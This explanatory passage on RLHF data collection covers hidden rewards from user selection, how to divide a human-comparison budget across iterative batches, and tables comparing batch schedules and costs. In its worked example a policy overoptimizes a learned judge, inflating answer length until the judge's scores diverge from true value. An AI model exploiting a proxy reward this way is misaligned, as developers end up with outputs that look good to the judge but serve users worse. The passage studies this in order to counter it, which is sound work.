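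Users can influence a model's training even if nobody treats their behaviour as a reward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studies models trained on selected outputs of earlier versions. If users do the selecting, for example by publishing only the texts they like, their choices act as a hidden reward that developers may struggle to control. Developers should therefore compare any new source of feedback with trusted judgments of the same answers before adding it.

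### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose a developer has $15,600 to spend on human comparisons at $1.30 each, which buys 12,000. The developer could use them all on the starting model's answers or save some for later policies. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the general form of the second plan, in which the developer collects comparisons in several large batches and updates the policy between them. The batches are large because updating a language model after every label would cost too much.

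We can compare the options using the length example. Here β is 0.03, the policy restarts from an average length of 2 in every round, and the developer fits the judge to all the pairs collected so far. The starting model's average true value is 1.58.

| Batches of labels | Average length after each round | Final KL divergence (nats) | Final true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 7.0 | 50 | 2.08 |
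| 6,000 and 6,000 | 7.0, 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.01 |
| 8,000 and 4,000 | 7.0, 4.2 | 9.9 | 2.41 |
| Three of 4,000 | 7.0, 2.8, 3.8 | 6.2 | 2.32 |
| Four of 3,000 | 7.0, 2.8, 3.8, 3.8 | 6.7 | 2.34 |
| 6,000, then three of 2,000 | 7.0, 4.9, 4.4, 4.1 | 9.2 | 2.40 |

The policy overshoots with a single batch and overcorrects with two equal batches. At length 7 the best slope is −0.4, which pulls the pooled slope down from 0.6 to 0.1. A third equal batch removes most of the overcorrection and a fourth adds little, similar to the plateau Wolf and colleagues found. Schedules with a larger first batch do slightly better here, though the best split would differ for another judge or β.

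The developer can also avoid the overshoot to length 7 by stopping the first policy's training early, since that policy mainly exists to write answers for people to judge. Sampling from several checkpoints, as Bai and colleagues did, would give the judge examples from throughout the policy's training instead of only the end.

A reasonable plan for the 12,000 comparisons would be as follows.

| Batch | Comparisons | Source of the answers |
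|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | The starting model |
| 2 | 2,000 | Several checkpoints of the first trained policy |
| 3 | 2,000 | Several checkpoints of the second trained policy |
| 4 | 2,000 | The third trained policy, if an audit finds that the judge has lost accuracy |

The first batch is large because, in experiments by Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was of little use. The developer holds back about 400 pairs from each batch to test the judge. A batch of 2,000 simple comparisons takes one person about 33 hours, so weekly updates are feasible. If the answers are long and difficult, a batch of the same size takes about 233 hours, or a week's work for six people.

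If the developer restarts the policy after every batch, it pays for up to four training runs instead of one. If a run costs $1,000, the three extra runs add $3,000 to the $15,600 spent on labels. If a run costs $50,000, they add $150,000, and two batches of 8,000 and 4,000 comparisons are better. If the audit after the third run finds no loss of accuracy, the developer can save the last 2,000 comparisons until the prompts, the users or the standard for good answers change.
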